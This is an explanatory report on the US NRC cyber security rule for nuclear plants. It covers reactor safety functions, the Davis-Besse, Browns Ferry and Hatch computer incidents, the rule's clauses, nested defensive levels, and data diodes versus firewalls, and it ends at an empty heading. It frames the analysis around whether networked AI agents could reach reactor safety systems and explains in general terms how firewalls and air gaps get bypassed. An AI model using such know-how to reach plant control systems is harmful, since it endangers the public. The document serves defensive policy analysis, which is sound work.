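# The NRC Cyber Security Rule and the Protection of Critical Digital Assets at Nuclear Plants

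## Reactor safety functions and the digital systems around them

The cyber rule, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), is a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Since March 2009, the rule has required nuclear power plants to protect the digital systems behind their safety, security and emergency preparedness functions from cyber attack. Plant owners comply in broadly the same way. They list the digital devices that matter most, place them behind nested network boundaries, and let data flow only outward at the innermost boundaries.

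This arrangement predates AI agents, which are AI models that can act through software tools, such as by running commands or using a network, with little human direction. Whether it would keep such agents away from a reactor depends on what a reactor needs to stay safe and how many of those needs depend on computers.

### What a reactor must always be able to do

A nuclear plant is a steam power plant that gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms in a reactor core. The splitting atoms also release neutrons, which split more atoms. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine and generator. US commercial plants come in two designs. In a pressurized water reactor, water under high pressure carries the heat to a steam generator, where it boils the water of a separate loop. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

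The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists three fundamental safety functions that any plant must fulfil in every state: control of reactivity, which in an emergency means stopping the chain reaction; removal of heat from the fuel; and confinement of radioactive material. After shutdown, the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep producing "decay heat", which according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual Pressurized Water Reactor Systems* is enough to damage the fuel if nothing removes it. An attacker could therefore cause an accident by disabling a reactor's cooling, even if the reactor shuts down normally.

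Confinement relies on three barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building (NRC, 2017). These are made of steel, zirconium and concrete, so no command can switch them off, but the equipment that supports them does respond to commands. After a pipe break inside containment, for example, sprays start automatically to condense the steam and lower the pressure.

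### From sensor to falling rod

The reactor protection system is the set of instruments, logic and actuators that shuts the reactor down when a measured value passes a limit. An undated engineering account, *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, follows the sequence in a common four-loop pressurized water reactor. With high coolant pressure as the example, it runs like this:

1. Four separate sensors measure the pressure, one for each of four channels.
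2. Each channel sends its reading to a bistable, a switch that changes state at a fixed limit.
3. Each bistable that trips actuates relays in two duplicate sets of logic, train A and train B. Each train checks whether at least two of the four channels have tripped.
4. If they have, the train cuts the current to a coil that was holding a breaker closed. A backup coil, which works the other way round and needs current to act, opens the same breaker.
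5. The open breaker cuts power to the drives that hold up the control rods. Between 40 and 60 clusters of rods, made of material that absorbs neutrons, drop into the core.

Either train can shut the reactor down alone. A power failure at the holding coil also opens the breaker and shuts the reactor down. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the time for full insertion of the control rods at a handful of seconds. It gives two reasons for having several channels: the system can be tested while the plant runs, and the failure of one sensor does not cause a shutdown.

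Because of the two-of-four arrangement, an attacker trying to block a high-pressure trip by falsifying readings would have to corrupt at least three of the four channels. Other measurements might still trip the reactor, since the Westinghouse design has 16 representative trip signals, and the operators can trip it by hand. Attacking something all the channels share would take less effort, so it matters a great deal whether separate channels run on the same software.

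Boiling water reactors can also stop the reaction with a standby liquid control system, which injects boron, a neutron absorber, and works independently of the control rods. Operators start it manually, and the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual Boiling Water Reactor Systems* describes it as relatively slow.

### Cooling and emergency power

After an ordinary shutdown of a pressurized water reactor, auxiliary pumps feed the steam generators, and the steam carries the decay heat to the condenser or into the open air. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant, the emergency core cooling systems inject borated water. Separate pumped systems cover high, intermediate and low pressures, each with two pumps, either of which is enough. The pumps can run on the plant's diesel generators. Tanks called accumulators need no electricity, because compressed nitrogen pushes their water in when the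 reactor's pressure falls far enough.

In a boiling water reactor, the high-pressure injection system needs no alternating current from the plant's supplies. If it fails, automatic logic opens relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure until the low-pressure pumps can inject. The NRC design criteria in *10 CFR 50 App A* require both an onsite and an offsite power supply, each able to support the safety functions alone.

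Most of this equipment still needs a start signal, valves in the right position and, if the grid is down, a diesel generator that runs. Digital devices have been arriving in exactly those places. In 2018 the NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* listed planned replacements that included the controls of systems supporting the emergency diesels, and circuit breakers with small digital devices inside them. (NEI is the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.)

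### Control and protection

Control equipment runs the plant, while protection equipment shuts the reactor down when a safety limit is reached. In a pressurized water reactor, a tank called the pressurizer regulates coolant pressure. If pressure drifts down, control equipment switches on heaters that boil some of the water and raise the pressure. If pressure keeps falling to a set limit, the protection system trips the reactor. The NRC describes the same division in boiling water reactors, where one system moves the rods and another varies the flow of water to set the power level, while a separate protection system rapidly shuts down the reactor.

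Control systems and protection systems have separate purposes, but a failure in the first can trigger the second. Low water in a steam generator and a turbine trip are both signals for automatic reactor shutdown. Somebody who tampered with the controls of the feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, would probably cause such a shutdown. That would cost the owner money and take a large generator off the grid, but it would threaten the public only if protection or cooling also failed.

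US regulations distinguish safety-related equipment from the wider class of equipment "important to safety". Safety-related equipment, as defined in *§ 50.2 Definitions* of the Code of Federal Regulations, is what a plant relies on during and after the accidents it was designed for to keep the coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down and keep it down, or limit the release of radioactivity. It includes the protection system and emergency cooling. The wider class covers equipment that helps provide reasonable assurance against undue risk to the public. The NRC added the balance of plant (the equipment outside the reactor and its safety systems, including the turbine and generator) to its cyber programme under this wider class, after an agreement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the reliability of the grid.

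### Analogue and digital equipment

US companies built the present fleet with analogue instruments, which run no software and represent a measured value as a voltage, a current or the position of a relay. *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Nuclear News, 2021) reports that the industry has spent more than 30 years replacing them with digital equipment ("I&C" is instrumentation and control). The replacement has been uneven. According to the Westinghouse account, archived in 2013, about 85% of the company's protection systems still processed their sensor signals with analogue equipment. About 70% had solid-state trip logic, which uses transistor circuits in place of relays and does not necessarily involve software, and the rest had analogue logic.

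Those shares are old, but much of the fleet still relies on analogue controls, according to the NRC (2026). The agency announced in January that it had approved a single digital protection system to replace several analogue safety systems at the two boiling water reactors at Limerick, Pennsylvania. It called this the first major digital retrofit of its kind that it had authorised at an operating plant. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reported that the owner will install the system in phases, with the digital control rooms going in during refuelling outages.

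Turbine controls went digital much earlier, with suppliers offering replacements from the late 1990s. A typical older plant may therefore have modern computers on its turbine and decades-old circuits in its trip logic. The old circuits have no software for a remote intruder to alter, but this protection comes from their age, not the cyber rule, and disappears when the owner modernises them.

### The plant's computers, from the outside in

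Layouts differ from site to site, but the networks and systems are usually arranged in a similar order. The company's business network is outermost. It handles email, purchasing and work orders, and connects to the internet. The site's own systems for maintenance, engineering and emergency response are further in. The plant process computer is next, and it gathers readings from across the plant and displays them to operators. False data there could mislead people, though the process computer does not normally move the control rods. The turbine and feedwater controls, by contrast, act on machinery. The protection system and the logic that starts emergency cooling are innermost. Guards' cameras, door locks and alarms form a separate group, which the cyber rule also covers.

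The inner systems are linked to the outer ones because engineers at their desks need temperature and vibration readings from the machines, and that data has to travel outward through these layers.

The cyber rule classifies systems by function, wherever they are in this layout. A critical system performs, supports or could harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness function. A critical digital asset is a digital device or piece of software that is part of a critical system or could affect one. Licensees, the companies that hold NRC licences, must protect these assets with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. The three barriers around the fuel follow the same principle. For computers, the NRC's version of defence in depth also includes the ability to detect an attack, respond to it and restore the affected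 equipment.

### Which documents bind a plant

Only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders impose binding requirements, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2014). The cyber rule is a regulation, so licensees must comply with it. It is also "performance-based", meaning the NRC sets the required result and leaves the method largely to the licensee.

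Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published in January 2010, describes one method the NRC accepts for complying with the cyber rule, and a licensee may propose another. The rule itself requires licensees to have a plan, although the trade site Utility Dive described the guide as "requiring plans" when the NRC revised it in February 2023.

Industry templates have no legal force of their own either. NEI wrote one, NEI 08-09, which the NRC endorsed in 2010. Each licensee must submit a cyber security plan for its own site and can adapt the template to write it. Once the NRC approves the plan, it becomes part of the plant's operating licence, as the agency noted in its December 2014 backgrounder *Cyber Security*. A trade body's suggestion about one-way data flow can thus become a condition that NRC inspectors enforce. Whether a particular plant must have a one-way barrier depends on its approved plan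 as well as the regulation.

### The attacker the plant must withstand

The design basis threat is the NRC's general description of the adversary a licensee must be able to defend against. It has been part of the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's published Q&A on the subject. The current text, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, is specific about physical attack, covering well-trained attackers willing to die, automatic weapons with silencers, insider help, and vehicle bombs on land and water, but its entry for computers consists only of the words "A cyber attack".

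In the years after September 2001, the NRC issued orders adding cyber attack to the design basis threat. It then wrote this into regulation with *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a final rule of 19 March. In *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*, the NRC's chairman had fully supported making cyber attack an explicit element of the threat. The rule's public wording does not specify the cyber attacker's level of skill or resources, and does not limit the attacker to human beings.

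In its 2014 account, the NRC noted that its regulations and guidance do not let licensees consider the likelihood of a cyber event, although federal agencies do so for their own computers. A plant's managers also may not simply accept a cyber risk. A senior manager can suspend a security measure only in an emergency, when public health and safety immediately require it.

### What "unable to reach" can mean

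Would the isolation of US nuclear plants make it physically impossible for networked AI agents to reach reactor safety functions? In its 2014 backgrounder, the NRC described critical digital assets as "isolated from the Internet" and said this separation protected against "many cyber threats", but it still required every plant to have a cyber security plan. "Isolated", like "unable to reach", can describe three different situations.

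- **No electronic path exists.** An analogue trip channel wired only to its own sensor and logic is an example. So, for incoming traffic, is a data diode, a device that carries data one way because the hardware for the return direction is missing. The attacker's skill makes no difference, because no signal can arrive.
- **A path exists but is guarded.** A firewall between two networks passes some traffic and blocks the rest. Its strength depends on its settings, on flaws in its software and on how good the attacker is at finding them, so a more capable AI agent changes the answer.
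- **People are forbidden to create a path.** A technician could connect a laptop or a memory stick to a cabinet, and a procedure prohibits it or sets conditions. Here the protection depends on people following the procedure, and on the laptop being clean when they are allowed to use it.

An attacker can also reach a device without defeating a safety function, as in the example of the four pressure channels. But "physically impossible" is accurate only where no path exists, and a single plant can have no path to its trip logic, a firewall for its turbine controls and a written procedure for its maintenance laptops.

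## Early computer incidents and the rule of 2009

The NRC began regulating computer security at nuclear plants through orders, which impose requirements beyond existing regulations and take less time than a rulemaking with public comment. After September 2001, the agency reviewed security at the facilities it regulates. In February 2002 it issued order EA-02-026, which required power reactor licensees to take interim measures against physical and computer-based attacks. In the order, the agency also warned licensees about outside connections that bypass a network's protections. In January 2003, a worm entered a nuclear plant in Ohio through such a connection.

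### The Slammer worm at Davis-Besse

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program, although Microsoft had released a patch on 10 July 2002. Each infected server sent copies to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began to do the same.

The worm reached the Davis-Besse plant on 25 January 2003. The NRC (2003) described the incident in an information notice, a kind of warning that requires no action from licensees. The worm's traffic overloaded the site network until the computers could not communicate with each other. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes.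 Plant control and protection functions kept working.

Operators use both systems to watch pressure and temperature during accidents, but an NRC spokesman told CBS News that neither formally counted as safety equipment. The display had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, according to OODA Loop (2003), a news digest. Davis-Besse had also been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor vessel's head, and its reactor held no fuel. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how operators would have coped with the same loss during an accident at full power.

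The company's firewall blocked the traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant's T1 line (a leased high-capacity telephone line) joined the corporate network behind the firewall, and the consultant's server had caught the worm. The worm could spread from the corporate network to the plant network because the owner, FirstEnergy, did not install a firewall between the two until after the incident. Information technology staff had handled the order of February 2002 without telling the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Those engineers had not heard of the Microsoft patch either.

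Slammer was hostile software, but it picked its targets at random, so nobody had singled out Davis-Besse. The NRC found that FirstEnergy had not violated the agency's requirements. Edward Markey (2003), a congressman from Massachusetts, asked the NRC's chairman whether the rules should be revised, since a worm had got round a firewall and disabled monitoring computers without any violation. He also asked whether the agency would now require every network connection to a plant to pass through a firewall, and why it had taken seven months to warn other plants.

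When it announced the notice, the NRC pointed out that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data (OODA Loop, 2003). This requirement covered the systems that shut down and cool the reactor, but not the computers that failed at Davis-Besse.

### From the second order to self-assessment

In April 2003 the NRC issued order EA-03-086, which revised the design basis threat to include cyber attack. The agency also sent teams to study four of the country's 104 plants and completed that work in 2004. The teams found "common vulnerabilities relating to the network architecture", according to an NRC reply that Markey quoted.

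In October 2004 the NRC published NUREG/CR-6847, a method plants could use to look for their own cyber security weaknesses. NEI based NEI 04-04, its guide to setting up and running a cyber security programme, on this method. The NRC endorsed the guide in 2005, and plant owners followed it voluntarily. NRC chairman Dale Klein reported in a letter to two members of Congress that every plant had completed a self-assessment in May 2007 (NRC, 2007).

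The congressmen had asked whether the NRC knew which plants used controllers that someone could operate remotely. Klein answered that the staff would review the self-assessments to find out. More than five years after the first order, the agency apparently still lacked complete information on remote access to plant controllers.

### The traffic failure at Browns Ferry 3

The congressmen were writing about an event at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company. On 19 August 2006 the reactor lost both of its recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. High power with low flow can make a boiling water reactor unstable, so the operators followed procedure and shut it down by hand. The reactor was at 40% power, according to Klein's letter.

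The NRC (2007) explained the failure in an information notice the following April. The controllers that set the speed of the pumps had stopped responding, as had the controller of the condensate demineralizer, which purifies water on its way back to the reactor. All of them shared one Ethernet network, the plant's integrated computer system. When a device broadcasts a packet of data on such a network, every other device must spend time reading it, even if the packet is meant for only one of them. With enough traffic, some devices lock up. Tests at the site confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to freeze the pump controllers.

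The operators recovered the controllers by turning their power off and on and resetting them. All safety-related systems worked as designed, but the NRC said the event had "unnecessarily challenged" them.

TVA never established where the traffic came from. The demineralizer controller might have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or the traffic might have disrupted the controller too, which its manufacturer thought more likely. Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, who respectively chaired the House homeland security committee and its cyber security subcommittee, argued that nobody could rule out an outside attack until the source was known. They called the assumption that it was not an attack "unjustifiable" without an independent review of the logs, according to Electricity Forum's *2006 Shutdown Spurs Call For Investigation of Nuclear Cybersecurity*.

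Klein replied that the control network was physically and electrically independent of any network that connected to the outside. He added that the controllers had no remote access and that the way they had failed did not suggest an external source. A TVA spokesman had also told The Register (2007) that the network was not connected to the one outside the plant, though it linked a very large number of devices inside.

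An internal fault is a much better explanation than a remote attack, since an attacker would have needed a path that neither TVA nor the NRC could find. This reasoning assumes they had a complete list of connections, which FirstEnergy had lacked. According to the congressmen's letter, the pump controllers had once had remote access but lost it before the incident, so a remote attack may have been possible earlier.

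According to the NRC, Browns Ferry 3 lost both pumps to a computer failure even though its control network had an air gap. The gap could keep outsiders away but could not limit how one device inside the network affected the others. TVA disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, did the same at Unit 2, and then developed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching vulnerable devices.

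### The software update at Hatch 2

Hatch 2, a boiling water reactor in Georgia, had a link between its business and control networks that its technicians knew about. On 7 March 2008 the reactor shut down automatically from full power. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) contains the plant's own report from that afternoon, which gives water levels in inches above or below a reference mark in the reactor vessel:

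| Water level | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 3 inches above | The protection system shut the reactor down |
| 35 inches below | Two high-pressure systems started and began restoring the water |
| About 60 inches below | Lowest level reached |
| About 150 inches below | Top of the fuel |

The immediate cause was a loss of feedwater, the supply that replaces the water a reactor boils away. All the control rods went in. The operators had to take manual control of the high-pressure injection system because its flow was oscillating, but the other systems worked properly. The fuel stayed under roughly 90 inches of water.

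The plant did not yet know why the feedwater had failed. Three months later, Brian Krebs (2008) explained the cause in the *Washington Post* article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*. An engineer had installed a software update on a business network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update synchronised data between the two machines, and when the business computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The unit stayed shut down for 48 hours.

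Krebs wrote that the safety systems had mistaken missing data for a fall in the water level. The plant's notification describes a real fall, which is hard to dismiss because emergency pumps had to restore the water. The notification is the better source on the reactor and Krebs on the computers. Both accounts make sense if the reset disrupted the feedwater supply and the protection system then responded correctly to falling water.

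This was an accident, as the engineer did not know that the update would write to the control side. A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that staff had already found the two-way communication while looking for cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected it. The company later physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

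Joe Weiss, a control system consultant whom Krebs interviewed, argued that somebody can probably cause on purpose whatever can happen by accident. That seems right for the Hatch shutdown, because the link let a machine on the business network alter a control system. The incident is not evidence that an intruder could have used the link to block the shutdown or the emergency cooling. Weiss also complained that each automatic shutdown needlessly tests the safety systems, with some chance that one of them will fail.

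Krebs also reported that in May 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that TVA's internet-connected corporate network was linked to systems that controlled power production. His summary covers TVA as a whole, so it does not settle whether Klein had been right about the network at Browns Ferry.

### From the orders to the rule

The NRC began turning its orders into regulations in 2005 and was well into the process by the time of the Hatch shutdown. It changed the design basis threat first. The public comment period on that change ran from November 2005 to February 2006 and drew more than 900 responses, apparently only one of them about cyber security. The amendment became final in March 2007.

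The NRC introduced the requirement for a cyber security programme, 10 CFR 73.54, as one section of a broader rewrite of its physical security rules for power reactors. It took comments on the proposal from October 2006 to March 2007, held three public meetings, and published the final rule on 27 March 2009. Existing licensees had until 23 November 2009 to submit a cyber security plan and a proposed schedule. The deadline fell before the NRC had published Regulatory Guide 5.71 or endorsed the industry's template for a plan.

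### The clauses of 10 CFR 73.54

The text is short, and most of it is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the form in which the NRC adopted it in 2009. Paragraph (a) contains the basic duty. A licensee must provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat. Paragraph (a)(1) applies this to systems associated with four groups of functions:

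- Safety-related and important-to-safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor.
- Security functions. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the examples of computers that control access to vital areas, intrusion sensors and cameras.
- Emergency preparedness functions, including communications with people offsite.
- Support systems and equipment whose compromise would harm any of these functions.

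The rule covers more than the older category of safety equipment. It would very likely cover the display that Davis-Besse lost, as an aid to operators in an accident. The Browns Ferry pumps were not safety-related, but they could qualify as important to safety. Under the NRC's agreement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), that term also includes the balance of plant. FERC had first exempted NRC-regulated plants from its cyber standards for the grid, then reversed course, which threatened to make both agencies responsible for the same equipment. The industry and its critics still dispute how much equipment the rule should cover.

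Paragraph (a)(2) requires protection against cyber attacks that would corrupt or expose a plant's data or software, lock people out of the systems and information they use, or disrupt the working of networks and equipment. Each of the early incidents caused at least one of these harms. Slammer denied operators access to their displays, the Hatch update corrupted data on a control system, and traffic at Browns Ferry stopped equipment from operating. But only Slammer was a cyber attack. The rule would have required protection against somebody deliberately flooding the Browns Ferry network, while a faulty device doing the same thing is mainly a matter for the NRC's design and maintenance rules.

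Under paragraph (b), the licensee must analyse its systems and identify the assets that need protection, run a programme to protect them, and make that programme part of the plant's physical protection. The NRC calls these assets "critical digital assets" in its guidance, but the phrase does not appear in the rule. Since the later paragraphs mostly refer back to these assets, a device that the licensee fails to identify does not get most of the rule's protection.

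Paragraph (c) requires a programme designed to apply security controls to the identified assets, use defence in depth and mitigate the effects of attacks. Paragraph (c)(4) is the most demanding, because it requires the licensee to ensure that attacks do not adversely affect the functions of the protected assets. Read literally, "functions" means each asset's own function. An attacker who disabled one of four pressure channels would defeat that channel's function, even though the reactor could still shut down.

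Paragraph (d) covers how the programme is run, including training for staff and contractors. Under (d)(3), a licensee must evaluate any modification to a protected asset beforehand to check that the asset will remain protected. At Hatch, the engineer updated a computer on the business network. Paragraph (d)(3) would have applied to that update only if the plant had itself noticed the computer's link to the control system and identified the computer as an asset needing protection.

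Changes to control networks still cause shutdowns. Control Global's *When digital communications became safety critical* describes a case at Hatch 1, citing an NRC inspection report of July 2026. Staff replaced a failed network switch in the turbine controls while the reactor was at full power. The new switch had a loop-prevention feature turned off, so traffic circulated and multiplied until it overwhelmed the turbine controllers. The turbine's control valves closed, and the reactor shut down about 40 minutes after the replacement. Inspectors found no sign that the switch's configuration had been adequately tested. The failure was similar to the one at Browns Ferry and happened 17 years after the NRC adopted the rule.

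Paragraph (e) requires a cyber security plan that explains how the licensee will meet the rule given the conditions at its site. The plan must also cover how the licensee will detect attacks in time, limit their consequences, correct the vulnerabilities that attackers used and restore the affected equipment. Under paragraph (f), the licensee does not have to submit its procedures and site-specific analysis for approval along with the plan, but NRC inspectors may examine them.

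### Outcomes without a network layout

The version of the rule in force in July 2026, before any change from the rewrite proposed that year, leaves the design of a plant's networks and their defenses to the licensee's plan, subject to NRC approval. It does not mention air gaps, data diodes, firewalls or the internet, or specify how many networks a plant should have or which of them may communicate.

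A connection between a protected system and another network does not in itself violate 10 CFR 73.54. A licensee could propose a well-guarded connection and try to persuade the NRC that it gives high assurance. A plant with a perfect one-way barrier could still violate the rule if an attacker could disable a protected device with an infected laptop. The claim that US law keeps reactors off the internet therefore needs a more specific source, usually a plant's approved plan, which may commit the plant to the defensive levels in the NRC's guidance.

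Safety design rules do not fill the gap entirely. The rule Klein cited in 2007, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), also specifies a result: credible failures in other systems, and their consequences, must not prevent safety systems from doing their job. He wrote that when reviewing safety systems, the NRC planned to ensure that no modem or other connection gave external networks access to them. That plan comes much closer to banning connections, but it describes how the agency reviews designs and covers only safety systems.

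Markey had wanted something more prescriptive in 2003, and there is a reasonable case for it, because an inspector can check whether a line bypasses a firewall much more easily than whether protection is "adequate". A flat ban on connections around the firewall would have covered the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, and a ban on two-way links between business and control networks the one at Hatch. If TVA and the NRC were right that the Browns Ferry network had no outside connection, neither ban would have helped there.

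The main advantage of an outcome-based rule is that it does not become obsolete when attackers improve. A firewall that was adequate in 2009 may not be adequate against a more capable intruder, and paragraph (a) then requires the licensee to do more, without any amendment to the regulation. This duty extends only up to the design basis threat, and it is effective only if the licensee or an inspector notices that the old protection is no longer good enough.

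## Defensive levels and one-way data diodes

Because 10 CFR 73.54 leaves network design to each plant, the layout that separates reactor systems from the internet comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, issued in January 2010, and Revision 6 of NEI's template, NEI 08-09, issued that April. Both arrange a plant's computers in nested levels, with the most important ones behind the most barriers. At the barrier nearest the reactor, the NRC wanted data to flow only outward, while NEI accepted a firewall in one of its examples.

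The NRC has since revised its guide, publishing drafts in August 2018 and March 2022 and issuing Revision 1 in February 2023. According to the NRC notice announcing it, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), the revision drew on inspections, documented cyber attacks and new technologies. Gavrilas's memo to the commissioners, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, adds that the staff were partly responding to a letter from the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The 2022 draft contains some telling changes of wording, but the staff marked it as not their final position, so Revision 1 may not include them.

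### The five levels

The NRC's 2010 guide describes one acceptable design with five concentric defensive levels, from Level 0 on the outside to Level 4 on the inside. A device at each boundary monitors and restricts traffic. The levels roughly match a plant's existing physical security areas, although a computer in one area can belong to a level normally associated with another.

| Level | Matching physical area | What typically sits there | Data flow |
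| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Vital area, which holds the equipment that matters most to safety | Reactor protection, emergency cooling controls, security systems and their support systems | Sends to Level 3, receives nothing from it |
| 3 | Protected area, behind physical barriers with controlled entry | Equipment that collects readings for displays and records | Sends to Level 2, receives nothing from it |
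| 2 | Owner-controlled area, the company's land around the protected area | Site networks for engineering and maintenance | Exchanges data with Level 1 through a guarded boundary |
| 1 | Corporate offices | Email, purchasing, work orders | Exchanges data with Levels 2 and 0 through guarded boundaries |
| 0 | Public area | The internet | Exchanges data with Level 1 |

The NRC specified the contents of Level 4 only. NEI's January 2010 *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, an earlier revision of the template, put data-collection equipment in Level 3 or higher. The other entries in the table describe common practice, and a licensee can arrange those levels differently.

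The NRC's draft guide *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022) proposes that a system's most important function should decide its level. A computer that both trips the reactor and logs temperatures would therefore go in Level 4. The NRC's list for that level leaves out emergency preparedness, presumably because emergency staff have to exchange messages with people offsite, and a one-way barrier would prevent that. The list includes equipment important to safety, a class that now covers the balance of plant, so the guide seems to put turbine controls in the same level as the protection system.

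The boundaries restrict traffic between levels, and the NRC allowed systems in the same level to communicate. The controllers that failed at Browns Ferry would probably have shared one level, so a boundary device would not have stopped the flood of traffic between them. The staff addressed this in the 2022 draft by adding segmentation within each level to their description of the design. NEI went further in one example, in which critical digital assets in the same level may not share a network.

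### Who starts a connection and which way data flows

Someone who opens a web page starts the connection but receives nearly all the data. Similarly, a boundary that lets only the inner computers start connections can still let a lot of data in. In 2010, the NRC set separate rules for which side may start a connection and which way data may flow.

The data-flow rule allows data to travel only one way from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The contact rule prohibits digital assets at a lower level from initiating communication with those at a higher level. The contact rule adds nothing at the two inner boundaries, because a request is itself data travelling inward, which the data-flow rule already blocks. At the outer boundaries, the contact rule is too strict if taken literally, because an outside mail server (Level 0) could not deliver a message to the company's business network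 (Level 1).

In the 2022 draft, the staff limited the contact rule to critical digital assets and replaced "prohibited" with "deny-all, permit-by-exception". A plant would block all contact from lower levels by default and allow particular exceptions, each with a complete justification and a security risk analysis. The staff left the data-flow rule unchanged and attached no exceptions to it. The text therefore better fits a narrow reading, in which the contact exceptions cover only assets outside Levels 3 and 4, such as emergency communications, and nothing changes within those levels. If the exceptions also covered the innermost levels, a licensee could argue for a guarded inward connection to a safety system.

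NEI was already less strict than the NRC in January 2010. In its template, NEI told licensees to eliminate or severely restrict contact from lower levels, and to show that a compromise of the remaining communication would not degrade the assets inside. It also permitted "direct" data flow only outward, and said that boundary devices should let nothing pass directly inward, including the handshakes computers use to open a connection. The word "direct" appears to allow an intermediate computer to receive a message from outside, check it and pass it on.

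### What may stand at the inner boundaries

In its April template, NEI (2010) asked each licensee to explain where its safety and security assets sit, what rules govern data flow between defensive levels, and how the plant enforces those rules. A plan can describe a data diode or air gap in one sentence, but if the plant uses a firewall, the plan must also give the firewall's filtering criteria. NEI calls data diodes and air gaps "deterministic" because they do not rely on software to filter traffic.

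NEI then gave two hypothetical sites, each with four levels. In Example 1, a diode or an air gap separates Level 3 from Level 2, while a firewall and a network intrusion detection system separate the safety assets in Level 4 from Level 3. In Example 2, diodes or air gaps isolate the safety assets from all other critical digital assets, and filtering devices such as firewalls protect the security assets. The wording of the NRC and NEI documents compares as follows:

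| Boundary or connection | NRC guide, 2010 | NRC draft, 2022 | NEI template, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 4 to Level 3 | "Only one-way data flow" | Same | Example 1: firewall. Example 2: diode or air gap around safety assets |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | "Only one-way data flow" | Same | Example 1: diode or air gap. Example 2: not specified |
| Contact from a lower level | "prohibited" | "deny-all, permit-by-exception" | January version: "eliminated" or "severely restricted" |
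| No digital connection at all | "preferred whenever feasible" | "a mechanism to meet many of the requirements" | Accepted as an alternative to a diode |

Example 1 matters most for reactor safety. The diode between Levels 3 and 2 would still leave an attacker on the internet with no path inward. But an attacker who got into Level 3 another way, for example through a technician's infected laptop, would find only a firewall in front of the reactor protection system. The NRC's own layout also puts a one-way boundary there. In Example 2 the safety assets are better protected, but the guards' cameras and door locks could have only firewalls in front of them.

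Neither 10 CFR 73.54 nor the guidance strictly requires a data diode. A licensee that adopts the NRC's guide must enforce one-way data flow, and in the 2022 draft the staff preferred doing so with hardware. An air gap is also acceptable. NEI's template allows a firewall in at least one position, and a licensee could in principle propose one elsewhere.

An ordinary firewall passes data in both directions. A common setting lets inner computers start connections and blocks those started from outside, but it has to let replies in for the allowed connections to work. An intruder who controls the outer computer can send a reply that exploits a flaw in the inner computer's software. A firewall set to drop every inward packet would behave like a diode until somebody changed the setting or an attacker exploited a flaw in the firewall.

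NEI's January template set many conditions for such devices. A firewall had to block all unauthorised traffic, filter by source, destination and protocol, keep logs for trained people to review, and examine more than the state of a connection, for instance by relaying messages through a proxy that reads their content. The licensee had to test it before use and after every rule change. NEI also wanted few enough connections that staff could cut the control networks off from the corporate network during a serious incident. It exempted data diodes from the filtering rules because they do not need a rule set to keep traffic out.

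NRC reviewers assessing a licensee's network design can consult *Secure Network Design*, which John Michalski and Francis Wyant of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the agency in 2012. It gives criteria for firewalls, switches, redundant paths and remote access across the whole plant, and discusses some layouts unsuitable for nuclear use to show their weaknesses. It considers the risks from communication errors and malfunctions as well as deliberate attacks, which fits the experience at Browns Ferry. But the NRC published it as technical background, not as guidance on meeting 10 CFR 73.54, so a licensee cannot rely on it to prove that a firewall is enough.

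An air gap removes the network path, but it also stops useful data from leaving. Plant staff then have to read values from a panel or carry them out on a disk or memory stick, which gives them an ongoing reason to ask for a network connection. In the 2022 draft, the NRC staff noted that many off-the-shelf devices come with communication features, so installing a new part can accidentally end an air gap. They told licensees to protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones.

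The staff also suggested analogue links as a form of digital isolation. The equipment at the far end receives only a value, such as a current that rises with the pressure, so nobody can send it a program over the link. This protects the equipment's software, but a false current could still give it a wrong reading.

| | Data diode | Air gap | Firewall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outward data | Continuous | Only what people carry | Continuous |
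| Inward data | None over that link | None over a network | Whatever the rules let through |
| What blocks it | Missing hardware | Missing connection | Software and its settings |
| What defeats it | Wrong installation, or another link | A new link | Any of these, a bad setting or a software flaw |

### How a data diode works

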